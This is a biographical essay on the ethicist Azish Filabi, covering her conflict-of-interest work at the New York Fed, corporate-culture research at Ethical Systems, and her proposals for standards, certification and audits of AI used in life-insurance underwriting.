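# Azish Filabi: from Federal Reserve ethics work to AI governance at the Maguire Center

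## Legal training and the New York Fed, 2005 to 2015

Azish Filabi is a lawyer and business ethicist. She works at The American College of Financial Services, a nonprofit that educates financial professionals, where she teaches business ethics as an associate professor and runs the Cary M. Maguire Center for Ethics in Financial Services. She writes about ethical culture in companies, financial regulation and, in recent years, the responsible use of artificial intelligence.

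AI enters Filabi's field when firms hand software part of a commercial decision, such as whether to insure an applicant, what to charge for the coverage, or whether to make a loan. The firms must still treat customers fairly, and someone must still answer for mistakes. Filabi's first work on AI dealt with life insurance. According to *Azish Filabi*, her current biography from The American College of Financial Services, she was nominated in 2024 to co-chair a New York City Bar Association subcommittee on AI in commerce and finance. She came to the subject from the law, after two years at a firm and eight at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed).

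| Years | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Curtis, Mallet-Prevost, Colt & Mosle | Associate |
| 2007–2012 | New York Fed | Counsel |
| 2012–2015 | New York Fed | Compliance officer; assistant vice president from July 2013 |
| 2015–2019 | Ethical Systems, at NYU's Stern School of Business | Chief executive, also styled executive director |
| 2019–2020 | BlackRock | Vice president, investment stewardship |
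| 2020– | The College | Executive director, now managing director, of the Maguire Center |

The overall dates for the New York Fed and Ethical Systems come from SIFMA's *Azish Filabi*, a biography on the website of the securities industry's trade association. Most of the other years come from Coursalytics' *Azish Filabi*, a profile in a directory of executive courses, and are less reliable. The BlackRock title comes from Kiplinger's *Azish Filabi, JD*.

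### Law school and corporate practice

Filabi earned her bachelor's and law degrees at the University of Virginia. She also has a master's in international affairs from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. If Coursalytics has the years right, she did the master's in 2004 and 2005, while finishing law school. She then joined Curtis, a New York law firm, as a corporate associate, or junior lawyer working on companies' contracts and transactions. Her biographies include no details of clients or deals from her two years there.

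Filabi remained interested in international work after her degree. In 2010, while at the New York Fed, she co-founded a committee in the international section of the New York State Bar Association. The World Economic Forum's *Azish Filabi*, a biography from her Ethical Systems years, calls it the Microfinance and Financial Inclusion Committee; more recent biographies use "social finance and enterprise", apparently for the same body. Microfinance means small loans and similar services for people whom ordinary banks do not reach. In 2013 she trained central bankers in Nairobi on financial regulation. She was therefore working on how finance serves its customers before she had an ethics job, though she has not described the committee as a step towards one.

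### A central bank that lends and supervises

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The New York Fed is the regional bank most involved in financial markets. It describes its work as carrying out monetary policy, delivering financial services, supervising financial institutions and producing research and analysis.

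The New York Fed's own structure contains a conflict of interest, meaning a situation in which a private interest could sway an official decision, or appear to. Bankers help oversee an institution that supervises banks. According to the New York Fed's account of its governance from Filabi's time there, the commercial banks in its district elect six of its nine directors. Three of those six represent the banks, and most have been bank officers or directors. To limit the conflict, the by-laws keep particular supervisory matters away from the directors, and the three who represent banks take no part in personnel or budget decisions for the supervision staff.

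Filabi arrived in 2007, just before the financial crisis. In normal times a Reserve Bank lends to commercial banks that are short of cash, and takes collateral, such as securities or loans, that it can keep if the borrower fails to repay. But in 2008 much of the trouble was in investment banks, an insurer and the markets where companies borrow for a few weeks at a time. The Federal Reserve Act allowed the Board, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", to authorise a Reserve Bank to lend to firms that were not banks.

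Some of this lending went directly to one company. On 16 September 2008, for example, the Board authorised the New York Fed to help the insurer AIG. Other lending went through broad-based facilities, which were open to any firm that met set terms. One of these, the Commercial Paper Funding Facility, dealt in commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies sell to cover everyday costs and usually repay by selling more. When investors stopped buying it, companies with sound businesses could have run out of cash, so the New York Fed financed a special vehicle that bought the paper instead. General Electric received $16 billion through the facility, according to *The Sanders Report on the GAO Audit on Major Conflicts of Interest* (2011), a critical account from Senator Sanders's office. The San Francisco Chronicle put total crisis aid at $3.3 trillion.

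Lawyers had to turn each of these decisions into terms specifying who could borrow, against what collateral, and what would happen on default. According to SIFMA, Filabi worked on several of the teams that "structured" this lending, both direct and broad-based. Ethical Systems' *Meet Azish Filabi, our new CEO*, the notice of her appointment, places her on the team "implementing" the bank's interventions and liquidity facilities. "Implementing" suggests a more modest role than "structuring", and the notice was written closer to the events. Both accounts establish that she was one of many lawyers who worked on the crisis lending, but neither connects her with AIG, the commercial paper programme or any other named facility.

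The lending also raised concerns about conflicts of interest among New York Fed staff. Congress ordered an audit from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its investigative arm, which reported in July 2011. The New York Fed barred its staff from owning bank shares, but the ban did not specifically cover shares in the nonbank companies that received emergency help. For those holdings, the New York Fed relied on a general criminal statute about conflicts of interest. GAO concluded that the existing standards might not be enough to avoid the appearance of a conflict in every situation, given the size of the assistance and the public attention to it.

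The best-known case involved AIG. Three days after the Board authorised help for the company, William Dudley, a senior New York Fed official, received a waiver that let him keep his AIG shares, according to ProgramBusiness' *Audit Reveals Geithner Gave Top Official Waiver to Hold AIG Shares*, a reposted news story. Other employees also received waivers, and some had to sell. GAO did not judge whether the waivers were appropriate, and noted that such decisions depend on the case and involve subjective judgement. It made seven recommendations to the Board, covering conflicts of interest and other matters.

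### The ethics post

Around 2012 Filabi moved from lending and regulatory law into compliance, the work of making sure an organisation and its staff follow laws, regulations and internal rules. Ethical Systems described her as an assistant vice president for ethics and compliance "since 2012", but *Officers of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, the staff list for the end of 2012, lists her as a compliance officer. The New York Fed (2013) announced her promotion to assistant vice president on 19 July of that year, and by December it listed her as "Ethics Officer and Assistant Vice President". She probably changed jobs in 2012, and later biographies attached the higher title to that date.

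According to SIFMA, which has the only description of her work at the New York Fed, she managed a conflict-of-interest programme for the staff who supervised financial institutions, and provided training and outreach on the bank's code of conduct. The code is public, so it is possible to describe in some detail how such a programme worked.

The New York Fed's *Code of Conduct* (2009), which was still on the bank's website in October 2012, barred employees from owning or controlling shares or bonds in a bank, another deposit-taking institution, or an affiliate of either. Shares belonging to a spouse or minor child generally counted as the employee's own, with some exceptions, such as shares the spouse owned before the marriage. Employees could hold publicly traded mutual funds that did not concentrate on financial companies, and they could have ordinary bank accounts.

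Enforcing such a ban requires knowing what people own, so all officers and anyone with a substantial part in supervising banks file a disclosure statement at least once a year. Between filings, an employee can take a question to the Ethics Officer, who advises on it and may put a short report in a confidential file. The Ethics Officer may also circulate past advice to all staff with the names removed, which gives the bank something like case law.

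Recusal, or staying out of a decision, rests on the criminal statute that the New York Fed relied on in the crisis. An employee may not take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter if it will have a "direct and predictable effect" on her financial interests. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the matter and those interests. A decision that moves the value of her shares only by moving the whole economy does not count. An effect is predictable if it is a real possibility and not a speculative one. The size of the gain or loss does not matter, although separate regulations exempt some small holdings.

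The test also covers the financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, a prospective employer and any organisation on whose board she sits, even unpaid. For this reason Dudley, who had since become the New York Fed's president, received a waiver to serve as vice chairman of the Economic Club of New York, a nonprofit discussion society. The New York Fed disclosed the waiver with his 2011 finances.

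Bank examiners face further rules in an appendix. An examiner may not work on matters involving any institution that employed her in the previous twelve months, or that employs her spouse, child, parent or sibling. The rules cover debts as well as shares, so an examiner with a student loan from a national bank may not examine that bank. She may still work on other supervisory matters involving it, such as an application, if her payments are up to date and she got no special terms. She may accept coffee and doughnuts from a bank she examines, but not lunch. An examiner who had lead responsibility for a bank in her final year on the job generally has to wait a year after leaving before working for it. Penalties for breaking this rule include a fine of up to $250,000 and an industry ban of up to five years.

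The New York Fed can order an employee to sell an investment if it violates the ban on holdings, or if it is permitted but would require her to recuse herself from so many matters that she could not do her job. She ordinarily has no more than 90 days to sell. The Ethics Officer can instead waive the ban in writing, after consulting the head of her department, if there are extenuating circumstances and the resulting recusals would not unduly interfere with her work.

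In a hypothetical case, an examiner's uncle dies and leaves her $60,000 of shares in a bank that her team examines. The ban does not apply while the executor still holds the shares, because the code makes an exception for undistributed estates. The criminal statute still applies, because she already stands to gain or lose from what her team finds and $60,000 is too much for the small-holdings exemption. She tells the Ethics Officer and steps off the examination.

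Some months later the executor transfers the shares to her, and now the ban does apply. She can ask for a waiver, since the code lists inheritance as an extenuating circumstance. But most of her work is on this bank, and she would have to stay off it for as long as she kept the shares. The Ethics Officer refuses the waiver and gives her 90 days to sell, after which she can return to her team. If her job had been to examine other banks, she might well have kept the shares. Much of the work of a conflicts programme presumably involves cases like this, in which nobody has done anything wrong.

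Filabi's job probably did not carry all the Ethics Officer's powers. Under the code, the Ethics Officer is a senior figure who reports to the bank's president and first vice president. The staff lists for 2012 and 2013 show Martin Grant, a senior vice president, as chief compliance and ethics officer, and a vice president, Barry Schindler, also ranks above Filabi. The code allows for deputies, and her position looks more like one of those. There is no record of whether she decided on waivers herself or prepared them for others.

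The Federal Reserve still requires every Reserve Bank to have a code of conduct, and the San Francisco Fed's *Code of Conduct* (2026) still has a separate appendix for supervision staff. The main change since her time is that the people who set monetary policy have faced much tighter limits on their own trading since 2022.

### "Regulation isn't the answer to every problem"

Filabi has traced her interest in ethics to the crisis rather than to the compliance job. According to *An EthicAlly in Financial Services* (2022), The American College of Financial Services' profile of the Maguire Center's staff, she first glimpsed the importance of ethics in finance while working at the New York Fed in 2008. She said she had learned that "regulation isn't the answer to every problem", because some people had gone on taking advantage of others and harming the environment "despite all the laws on the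 books". In her view, this made the decisions of individuals and firms extremely important.

Congress took nearly the opposite lesson from 2008 and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a very large body of new financial regulation. Filabi claimed that rules leave a good deal undecided, and that firms and the people in them have to deal with the rest. She was not arguing for fewer rules. The profile is promotional, and she was speaking fourteen years after the crisis, so it is weak evidence of what she thought at the time.

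The New York Fed's own experience still fits the claim rather well. Its staff had a precise rule about bank shares, but when the emergency money went to an insurer, conflicts had to be judged case by case under a general legal standard. Filabi does not make that connection in the profile, so the idea that the conflicts work shaped her view is an inference. In 2015 she left the New York Fed for Ethical Systems, a group that brings academic research on ethical conduct to companies.

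## Ethical Systems and BlackRock: measuring company culture, 2015 to 2020

Ethical Systems began as an informal network of academics who studied business ethics. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at NYU's Stern School of Business, co-founded it to bring their research to companies, with the aim of "making ethics easy". It became a registered nonprofit in early 2015. That March its executive director, Bryan Turner, died in an accident, and its communications director ran it for five months during the search for a successor. Filabi took over in September. Haidt (2015) wrote in *Ethical Systems Year End Letter from Jon Haidt* that "the fit could not be better", given her background in compliance and regulation.

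In his letter, Haidt lists three problems the group wanted to solve. First, there was no agreed way to define or measure ethical culture, the shared norms in an organisation that make ethical or unethical conduct more likely. Second, company lawyers usually vetoed outside research on ethics because it carried legal risk and no clear benefit. Third, each research team proposed its own concepts and tested them on students, so knowledge did not build up. Filabi's published work there was mainly about the first problem.

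Much of the job was explaining research to people who run compliance programmes. Filabi gave talks to ethics officers and made a free e-book of conversations about behavioural science with the lawyer Jeffrey Kaplan. In 2017 Ethical Systems filed a brief in a Supreme Court case, arguing that the Dodd-Frank Act should protect employees who report misconduct inside their company as well as those who go to the securities regulator. The Court rejected this argument in 2018.

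### The "compliance arms race"

Filabi's opening argument, in *My First Week*, was about cost. She cited a newspaper report that put fines and litigation costs for the largest American and European banks at $80 billion, about $70 billion more than in 2009, and added that a more recent report put the figure closer to $300 billion. The two figures probably measure different things. The comparison with 2009 suggests that the $80 billion covers a single year, while *Banking Conduct and Culture* (2015), by the G30, a group of senior financiers, officials and academics, gives $300 billion as the total of fines on the largest global banks since the financial crisis.

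Fines are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since they rise when regulators become stricter even if banks behave as before. Filabi acknowledged that some people saw the figures as a sign of widespread ethical lapses and others saw better enforcement. Either way, she thought the situation was unsustainable for companies and that they should stop treating punishment as the solution to cultural problems.

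Companies in the United States have had a strong reason to build compliance programmes since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began offering lighter penalties to firms with effective ones. In *Are We in a Compliance Arms Race?*, a post from about 2017, Filabi described a cycle in which a company spends more on compliance, misconduct stays at the same level, and calls for still more controls follow. She credited the term "compliance arms race" to Mind Gym, a training firm.

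Her explanation came largely from the legal scholar Todd Haugh. He argued that company programmes copy prosecutors' methods, with rules, monitoring, investigations and punishments, partly to avoid prosecution. They also copy some faults of the criminal law, including vague and overlapping rules and uneven enforcement. An employee who sees the company punish one person and overlook another can tell himself that the company is not serious about the rule, which makes the rule easier to break.

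The threat of a penalty may also make people more likely to weigh costs and benefits, and so could "in some cases increase misbehavior", Filabi (2018) wrote in *Azish Filabi Presents on Measuring Corporate Culture at the 2018 OECD Conference*. Suppose a supplier offers a buyer an expensive watch. If there is no penalty, the buyer may ask whether it is right to take it. If there is a $200 fine and a small chance of getting caught, she may instead decide the watch is worth the risk.

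There is experimental evidence for this. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, found in two studies that people cooperated less under a weak sanctioning system than under none. The second study suggested that sanctions led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. The experiments are a good argument against token fines, but they do not show that people behave worse when the penalty is heavy and likely.

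Filabi's arms race post relied more on a 1999 survey by Linda Treviño, a management scholar, and colleagues, who questioned over 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Where employees thought the compliance programme existed to protect top management from blame, they saw more misconduct and were less likely to raise it with managers. *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017) reports another result that the post leaves out. Programmes that employees saw as mainly about preventing, detecting and punishing violations were "still helpful", although values-based programmes did better. The survey is therefore evidence against programmes that employees think exist to protect top management, more than against enforcement. It also cannot rule out that misconduct by managers made employees cynical about the programmes.

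The growth in compliance is the easier part of the "arms race" claim to support. According to *A Very Special Regulatory Milestone* (Laufer, 2017), J.P. Morgan had more compliance, risk and control staff than New York City had uniformed police officers. It is much harder to show that these staff made no difference. Filabi pointed to surveys of how much misbehaviour employees observe, but nobody knows how much misbehaviour they would have seen without the programmes, and training may make people better at noticing it.

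Filabi's post ends by calling compliance programmes necessary, but she wanted companies to design them around how employees behave, start small and measure the results. Legal scholars still make related arguments. In *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, Root Martinez (2026) proposes that a programme should follow from the firm's own purpose, risks and ethical standards, because enforcement authorities have to accept imperfect compliance, while a firm can hold itself to a higher standard.

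### Five dimensions of ethical culture

Treviño defines ethical culture as employees' understanding of "how we do things around here in relation to ethics". They get that understanding from formal sources, such as training, codes and bonuses, and from informal ones, such as stories and their managers' behavior. The messages often conflict. If a company's code requires employees to put customers first but their bonuses depend only on sales, many employees will conclude that sales matter most.

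To measure company culture, Ethical Systems convened nine researchers, with Treviño as chair. In 2018 Filabi and Caterina Bulgarella won an award from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for a paper summarising the resulting framework. Bulgarella's *A Two-Factor Model of Ethical Culture* describes the framework in detail. Each of its five dimensions has a "disqualifier" that a company should minimise and a "qualifier" that it should build up.

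| Dimension | What it covers | Disqualifier | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social contract | How the organisation treats people and they treat each other | Unfairness | Trust |
| Leadership behaviour | Managers' influence on ethics | Abusive behaviour | Ethical leadership |
| Organisational ethos | Deep-rooted assumptions about how people behave | Selfish orientation | Benevolent orientation |
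| Individual perceptiveness | The insight people bring to ethical problems | Lack of awareness | Empathy |
| Response to misconduct | What people do when they see it | Fear of retaliation | Speaking out, and believing it will help |

A company should address the disqualifiers first. If staff admire the chief executive but expect their own manager to punish them for reporting a problem, the company should deal with the retaliation before spending money on leadership training.

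The researchers tested their questions in 2016 and 2017, at two companies and in online surveys of people who did not name their employer. The 1,358 respondents answered questions about their employer's culture and said how often they had seen misconduct, including about 30 specific kinds such as padding expenses, giving kickbacks and sexual harassment. The researchers then used linear regression to estimate how well each part of the culture predicted observed misconduct, ethical decision-making and commitment to the employer.

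Bulgarella reports that both disqualifiers and qualifiers affected outcomes such as lying to a supervisor, stealing from the company and falsifying reports. She doesn't say how large these effects were, so readers can't tell which dimensions matter most. The same people also rated the culture and reported the misconduct, so someone angry with their employer may have rated the culture poorly and reported more misconduct. The pilot makes it plausible that the survey measures something real, but it doesn't show that improving a company's scores would reduce misconduct.

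Ethical Systems has since cut the survey to 20 questions. The new version, described in its *Corporate Culture Assessment*, treats trust and fairness as one factor because they were almost statistically indistinguishable. *Corporate Culture Assessment* also cites a 2019 study that applied the two-factor model to employees' reviews of their companies and found that the disqualifiers were associated with worse financial performance. This is useful support because the study used a different kind of data.

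### What regulators should do with it

In October 2014, while Filabi was still at the New York Fed, its president, William Dudley, urged banks to develop a common, anonymous survey of their culture. An independent third party would run it each year and share the results with supervisors. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi adopted much of this plan. They wanted regulators to require regular culture assessments, preferably with a standard survey for each industry so that firms could compare themselves with similar ones. Regulators should not dictate what a firm's culture ought to be. (Regular checking returns in Filabi's later work on AI, as audits of systems already in use.)

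They were more cautious than Dudley about who should see the survey answers. If regulators can read the underlying data, firms have a reason to manipulate it and employees have a reason to keep quiet. But without pressure from regulators, many firms will not examine their culture closely. They proposed that each industry set up a neutral body to run the surveys and pass on results, with penalties for companies that refuse to take part. They cited two industry bodies that already worked on standards, one for American defence contractors and one for British banks. In a 2018 article for Ethical Systems, *New paradigms to tackle age-old governance problems*, Filabi went further, saying that regulators should ask about a firm's policies on culture without seeing the underlying data.

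Companies would have to act on what they learned. If employees say they would not report misconduct because they expect retaliation, the company should find out why they expect it and fix the cause. It can then repeat the survey to see whether the change worked. Surveys before and after a new bonus plan, for instance, can give some idea of whether the plan improved or damaged the culture.

The authors argue that perceptions are the right thing to measure, because employees act on the messages they believe they are getting, whatever management meant to convey. This is part of their answer to the obvious objection that a survey records what employees think, while regulators care about what they do. Misconduct is also hard to observe directly because people hide it, and junior staff often know about it when executives do not.

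The authors also suggested ways to make the answers more reliable. An outside party can keep the answers anonymous. The questions should ask what employees have seen others do, because employees are more honest about that than about their own conduct. Companies can then compare the results with lawsuits, enforcement actions and internal complaints. The authors conceded that people who profit from a corrupt workplace will probably lie.

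This answers the objection fairly well when the aim is to find a department in trouble. It is less convincing as proof that culture programmes prevent misconduct, which would require following companies over time. The authors claimed that regular assessments would have prevented the scandals at Wells Fargo, where staff opened accounts without customers' consent, and at Volkswagen, where engineers cheated emissions tests. They said this depended on employees answering honestly and senior managers taking serious action, which is a lot to assume about either company.

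### Procedural fairness

In Ethical Systems' *Featured Business Ethics and Compliance Expert*, an interview from around 2017, Filabi chose procedural fairness when limited to one piece of ethics advice for companies. Procedural fairness concerns whether people see the process behind a decision, rather than its outcome, as fair. Someone who misses a promotion may accept the result if she knew the criteria, had a chance to make her case and saw the company apply the same standard to everyone. If her manager picked a friend, she learns that personal ties can decide promotions there, and may well apply that lesson elsewhere.

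Filabi gave two main reasons. She said fair procedures make employees more engaged and more concerned with the company's long-term value. She also said employees tend to equate fairness with ethics, so a company that treats them unfairly will struggle to persuade them that it takes its code of conduct seriously. This fits her worry about uneven enforcement in compliance programmes, though she did not connect the two in the interview.

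The evidence for fairness in general is stronger than the evidence for procedure in particular. In Treviño's 1999 survey, employees who felt fairly treated were more committed to the company and more willing to bring managers bad news. But the questions covered general fairness, rewards and punishments, and respectful treatment by supervisors, and did not isolate how decisions were made. Although Filabi's advice is sensible, the survey cannot show that procedure matters more than, say, fair pay.

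### BlackRock

In 2019 Filabi joined the investment stewardship team at BlackRock, an asset manager that holds shares in thousands of companies for its clients, many of whom are saving for retirement. Shares usually carry votes on who sits on the board, how much executives earn and what other shareholders propose. Investors mostly vote by proxy, without attending the meeting, and the stewardship team decides how BlackRock will vote.

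According to SIFMA, Filabi led the work on governance, sustainability and proxy voting for a portfolio of companies. Kiplinger lists executive pay, board quality and diversity, and disclosure of environmental and social risks among her topics. Neither source names the companies. Tapestry Networks' *Matthew Vahidi* describes a more recent vice president on the team. He is lead analyst for one sector, regularly meets executives and directors, and votes BlackRock's shares, so Filabi's job was probably similar.

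The other half of the work is engagement, which means talking to companies about how they are run and what BlackRock expects. If an analyst thinks a director sits on too many boards to do the job properly, she can raise it with the company. If nothing changes, BlackRock can vote against the director's re-election. It cast more than 700 votes against directors for this reason in the year to June 2020, according to the *Investment Stewardship 2020 Annual Report* (Edkins, Novik-Sandberg and colleagues, 2020). BlackRock's *2021 Stewardship Expectations* records that the team held more than 3,000 engagements with over 2,000 companies in the same period.

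BlackRock still sided with management most of the time. Edkins and colleagues report that it opposed at least one management proposal at 37% of shareholder meetings, but a single meeting can include many proposals. In the United States, it voted against management on only 7% of proposals, according to Morrison's *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2020). It supported 15% of the 1,087 shareholder proposals on environmental, social and governance matters.

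Investors have a more distant view of a company than Ethical Systems could get through surveys. They can question directors, read disclosures and vote on pay, but they do not normally ask employees whether they are afraid to report a problem. Filabi has not said what she learned from her job at BlackRock, which lasted about a year. In 2020 she moved to The College to run the Maguire Center.

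## The Maguire Center and the first work on AI in life insurance

The American College describes the Maguire Center as the only ethics center at an academic institution that works exclusively on financial services. Cary Maguire, an oil and gas businessman, began funding fellowships there in 2009 and later committed $2.5 million, according to the College's *Kevin Gibson Named Cary M. Maguire Fellow In Applied Ethics*. In a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet, he blamed the bank failures of 2008 and 2009 largely on unethical behavior.

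According to her biography from The College, Filabi runs the Center's annual forum on ethical leadership and founded its certificate program on building trust. She holds the Charles Lamont Post Chair of Business Ethics, and she designs and teaches courses for the master's degree in financial planning and for financial advisers' professional designations.

### The trust study

The Center's main research project in Filabi's first years there was a study of trust in financial services. At Ethical Systems, she had worked on surveys of employees about their company, but for this study researchers questioned executives and then customers.

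Caterina Bulgarella, who had written up the culture framework at Ethical Systems, carried out the first phase. For *An Analysis of The State of Stakeholder Trust* (Bulgarella, 2021), she and her colleagues interviewed 15 senior executives at American insurers and asset managers for 45 minutes each. The executives thought customers were cynical about the industry but less so about their own advisers. Some doubted that trust affects what people buy, since customers who say they want an ethical company may still choose the best return. Domarina Oshana, the Center's research director, later told The American College of Financial Services that leaders often saw trust as a problem at other companies rather than their own.

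The second phase was an online survey of more than 1,500 American adults in May and June 2021, along with two focus groups and five interviews. One in three respondents had high trust in financial services, according to The American College of Financial Services' *Bullish About Trust* (2022). Of the seven service industries in the survey, only healthcare (42%) and education (37%) scored higher. People with low trust tended to have lower incomes and less education. The American College of Financial Services' *The State of Trust in Financial Services* (2022) reports that they were also more likely to have no loans or debt, which may mean they avoid the financial system altogether.

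Some of the Center's conclusions go further than its data. It reported that customers care more about simplicity than about fees, but the figures were 60% and 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The American College of Financial Services (2023) also reported that personal experience of a type of company raises trust in it by 12 to 19 points on a 100-point index. But trust may partly lead to experience, since people who distrust investment apps are unlikely to open an account with one.

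Customers said they would tolerate a company whose values they did not share if it was cheap or convenient, but seeing it treat people unfairly seemed to be a "deal breaker". This finding fits Filabi's earlier emphasis on fairness. In 2022, Filabi described a planned third phase that would map the other groups with a stake in financial companies.

### How AI entered her work

In the first round of interviews, executives told Bulgarella that AI made underwriting faster and spared applicants medical tests, which some minority customers are reluctant to take for historical reasons. They also admitted that some variables in these systems damage trust, and that buying a "black box" algorithm from another company makes an insurer's decisions less transparent.

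Bulgarella's paper, dated February 2021, already cites work by Filabi and Sophia Duffy, a lawyer and accountant who teaches business planning at The College. Their white paper came out in March, so Filabi must have taken up the subject within about a year of arriving.

She does not seem to have explained publicly why she did. Duffy told legislators in 2022 that the two of them had started from the data used in underwriting and the possibility that a system could infer an applicant's race from it. Duffy and Filabi's 2021 opinion piece, *How big data risks 'proxy discrimination' in financial services*, mentions two recent events. George Floyd's murder had made advisers' clients more interested in companies' social policies, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write model rules, had adopted principles for AI in August 2020. These events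 help explain the timing, but not Filabi's own interest.

The early work borrows from her previous field. The opinion piece argues that a company's use of AI should reflect its ethical culture, including fair internal processes and leaders who accept feedback. The American College of Financial Services' *AI Ethics and Life Insurance* (2021), a summary of the white paper, recommends that companies encourage data scientists to speak up about ethical problems. It treats AI decisions much like other important corporate decisions.

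### Underwriting and proxy discrimination

In underwriting, a life insurer uses an applicant's age, health and habits to estimate how likely they are to die while the policy is in force, then decides whether to offer cover and at what price. Insurers traditionally collect this information through a questionnaire and often a medical exam. AI tools can add credit histories, purchases, criminal records, social media activity and data from phones and fitness trackers, and look for patterns that predict early death.

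Insurers have to discriminate in some ways to price risk. Duffy and Filabi count age and gender as fair factors in life insurance because insurers need them to estimate mortality. Discrimination is unfair when insurers charge a protected group different prices that the risk does not justify. Many states therefore restrict or ban the use of characteristics such as race.

Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables contain some of the same information. According to Duffy and Filabi, nearly 80% of states limit the use of zip codes in life underwriting, since where people live correlates with race. But a phone's location data can also reveal roughly where someone lives. Proxy discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral factor like this disproportionately affects a protected group.

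However, the law also lets insurers use a factor if it relates to "actual or reasonably anticipated experience", which in life insurance mostly means deaths. If people with low credit scores die somewhat earlier than other people of the same age, the insurer can defend the score with its claims data. But Black and low-income Americans have historically had less access to credit, so this legitimate factor is also a proxy that will count against them disproportionately.

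According to The American College of Financial Services' *AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (2021), existing standards set no threshold for how well a factor has to work. Each insurer can therefore justify its factors in its own way, and regulators have no common measure for comparing them.

A narrower definition might count a factor as a proxy only if it predicts deaths because it stands in for race. An insurer could check whether credit scores still predict deaths among applicants of the same race. However, the insurer would need to know or estimate each applicant's race, and a factor can easily predict deaths partly because it stands in for race and partly for other reasons.

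### Who answers for a mistake

On 5 March 2022 Filabi and Duffy presented their work in Las Vegas to a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organization of state lawmakers that writes model laws. A special committee on race in underwriting had asked NCOIL to examine AI, and the session was meant to be the first of several.

Filabi described a chain of companies, according to NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2022). Data aggregators collect records and draw inferences from them. Developers, often outside vendors, turn the data into an algorithm. The insurer buys the result and makes the decision. Regulators have authority over the insurer but little over the aggregators and developers, who know how the system works and are probably best placed to fix it.

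Filabi thought "algorithm bias" was a poor way to frame the problem and preferred to talk about mistakes and risk management. One kind of mistake is a wrong label, as when facial recognition software classifies a non-smoker as a smoker. Another is a design error, such as treating membership in a Facebook group for African American breast cancer survivors as relevant to mortality when it may not be, or including national origin where that is illegal. She put social effects in a separate category, because an algorithm can use accurate data lawfully and still leave some communities with less insurance.

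The smoking example shows why responsibility is hard to assign. The aggregator made the error, the developer relied on it, and the insurer charged the higher premium without knowing where the label came from. The applicant may not know that anyone analyzed her photograph, so she cannot correct the record.

"Mistakes" is a useful word for this case, and companies would probably accept it more easily than "bias". It fits the credit score less well, because every company in the chain may have done its job correctly. The framework covers that case through its standards for outcomes.

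### Standards, certification and audits

Filabi and Duffy's proposal has three parts, which The American College of Financial Services' summary and the 2022 presentation describe in similar terms.

| Part | When it applies | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| National standards | Before companies build or buy a system | The NAIC with the industry; laws would require companies to adopt them |
| Certification | Before use | The developer or insurer certifies its own system; an independent self-regulatory body oversees the process |
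| Audit | Periodically, during use | An independent third party, overseen by the same body |

The first standard is accuracy. For example, if an algorithm treats cigarette purchases as evidence of smoking, someone has to ask how often the buyer is the smoker.

The second is significance to the risk. An insurer could use any input with a causal link to mortality, but other inputs would have to meet an agreed threshold of accuracy and actuarial significance. Filabi suggested a sliding scale to the legislators, under which insurers could give smoking itself a lot of weight but would need more justification for using data further removed from it. This would fill the gap in the existing rules, although the proposal does not set the threshold.

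The third standard is target outcomes, such as the share of applicants in each demographic group who get an offer and the share who accept it. The acceptance rate matters because an insurer could make offers to every group at the same rate but at prices one group can't afford. The industry and regulators would choose the benchmark, which could be the insurer's intended clientele, its offer and acceptance rates before it used AI, or a more inclusive goal.

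Certification would cover the algorithm's design and how the company chose, tested and controlled the model. An audit would then check whether the system had worked as intended. Auditors could do much of this from the system's outputs, so a vendor would not have to reveal a proprietary algorithm. An auditor who worked with many insurers could also compare them.

### What a 5% threshold means

Filabi and Duffy discussed testing again at the Center's AI summit in April 2024. The American College of Financial Services' *Insights and Highlights* (2024) contrasts two approaches from their panel. A regulator could set an objective test, such as a 5% threshold for disparate impact by race, or let insurers develop their own methods. The 5% threshold could be defined in several ways, so the objective test may be less strict than it sounds.

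Take an invented insurer that makes offers to 80% of applicants in group A and 74% in group B.

| What "5%" limits | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in percentage points | 6 points | Fail |
| The gap relative to group A's rate | 7.5% | Fail |
| The probability of a gap this large by chance, with 100 applicants per group | About 31% | Pass |
| The same probability, with 1,000 applicants per group | About 0.1% | Fail |
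| The gap in points between applicants with the same smoking status | 0 points | Pass |

In the third and fourth rows, the insurer fails only if chance is an unlikely explanation, meaning a probability below 5%. A small insurer could therefore pass with the same offer rates as a large one that fails. The first two tests can also disagree. If group B's rate were 75.5%, the gap would be 4.5 percentage points, which passes, but 5.6% in relative terms, which fails.

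The last row assumes that the insurer makes offers to 90% of non-smokers and 40% of smokers in both groups, and that 20% of group A and 32% of group B smoke. Smoking then explains the whole gap. Most people would accept adjusting for smoking, because it causes early death. But if credit scores explained the gap instead, adjusting for them would hide the proxy that the test is meant to detect. Someone has to decide which factors are legitimate before the test can produce a result, so the framework needs its second standard as well as its third.

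Whether the system passes also depends on the benchmark. If the insurer had made offers to only 68% of group B before it used AI, the new system has halved the gap. It would meet a target based on past rates but could still fail the same tests in the table.

### Objections to the framework

At the NCOIL meeting, Representative Jim Dunnigan of Utah asked who would do the certifying and auditing. Duffy replied that the insurer or developer could certify its own work, while the auditor should be neither a regulatory agency nor a "completely industry facing company". Duffy suggested that an industry organization with data from many insurers might do the audits. Senator Robert Mills of Louisiana asked whether there were three data aggregators or 300. Filabi had no figure but guessed that the number was somewhere in the middle.

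A weakness of self-certification is that developers who want to sell an algorithm have a financial interest in finding that it meets the standards. The New York Fed's code would have required an employee with that kind of stake in a decision to stay out of it, though Filabi has not drawn the comparison. The proposal's main safeguards are the independent audit and laws that would make the standards compulsory.

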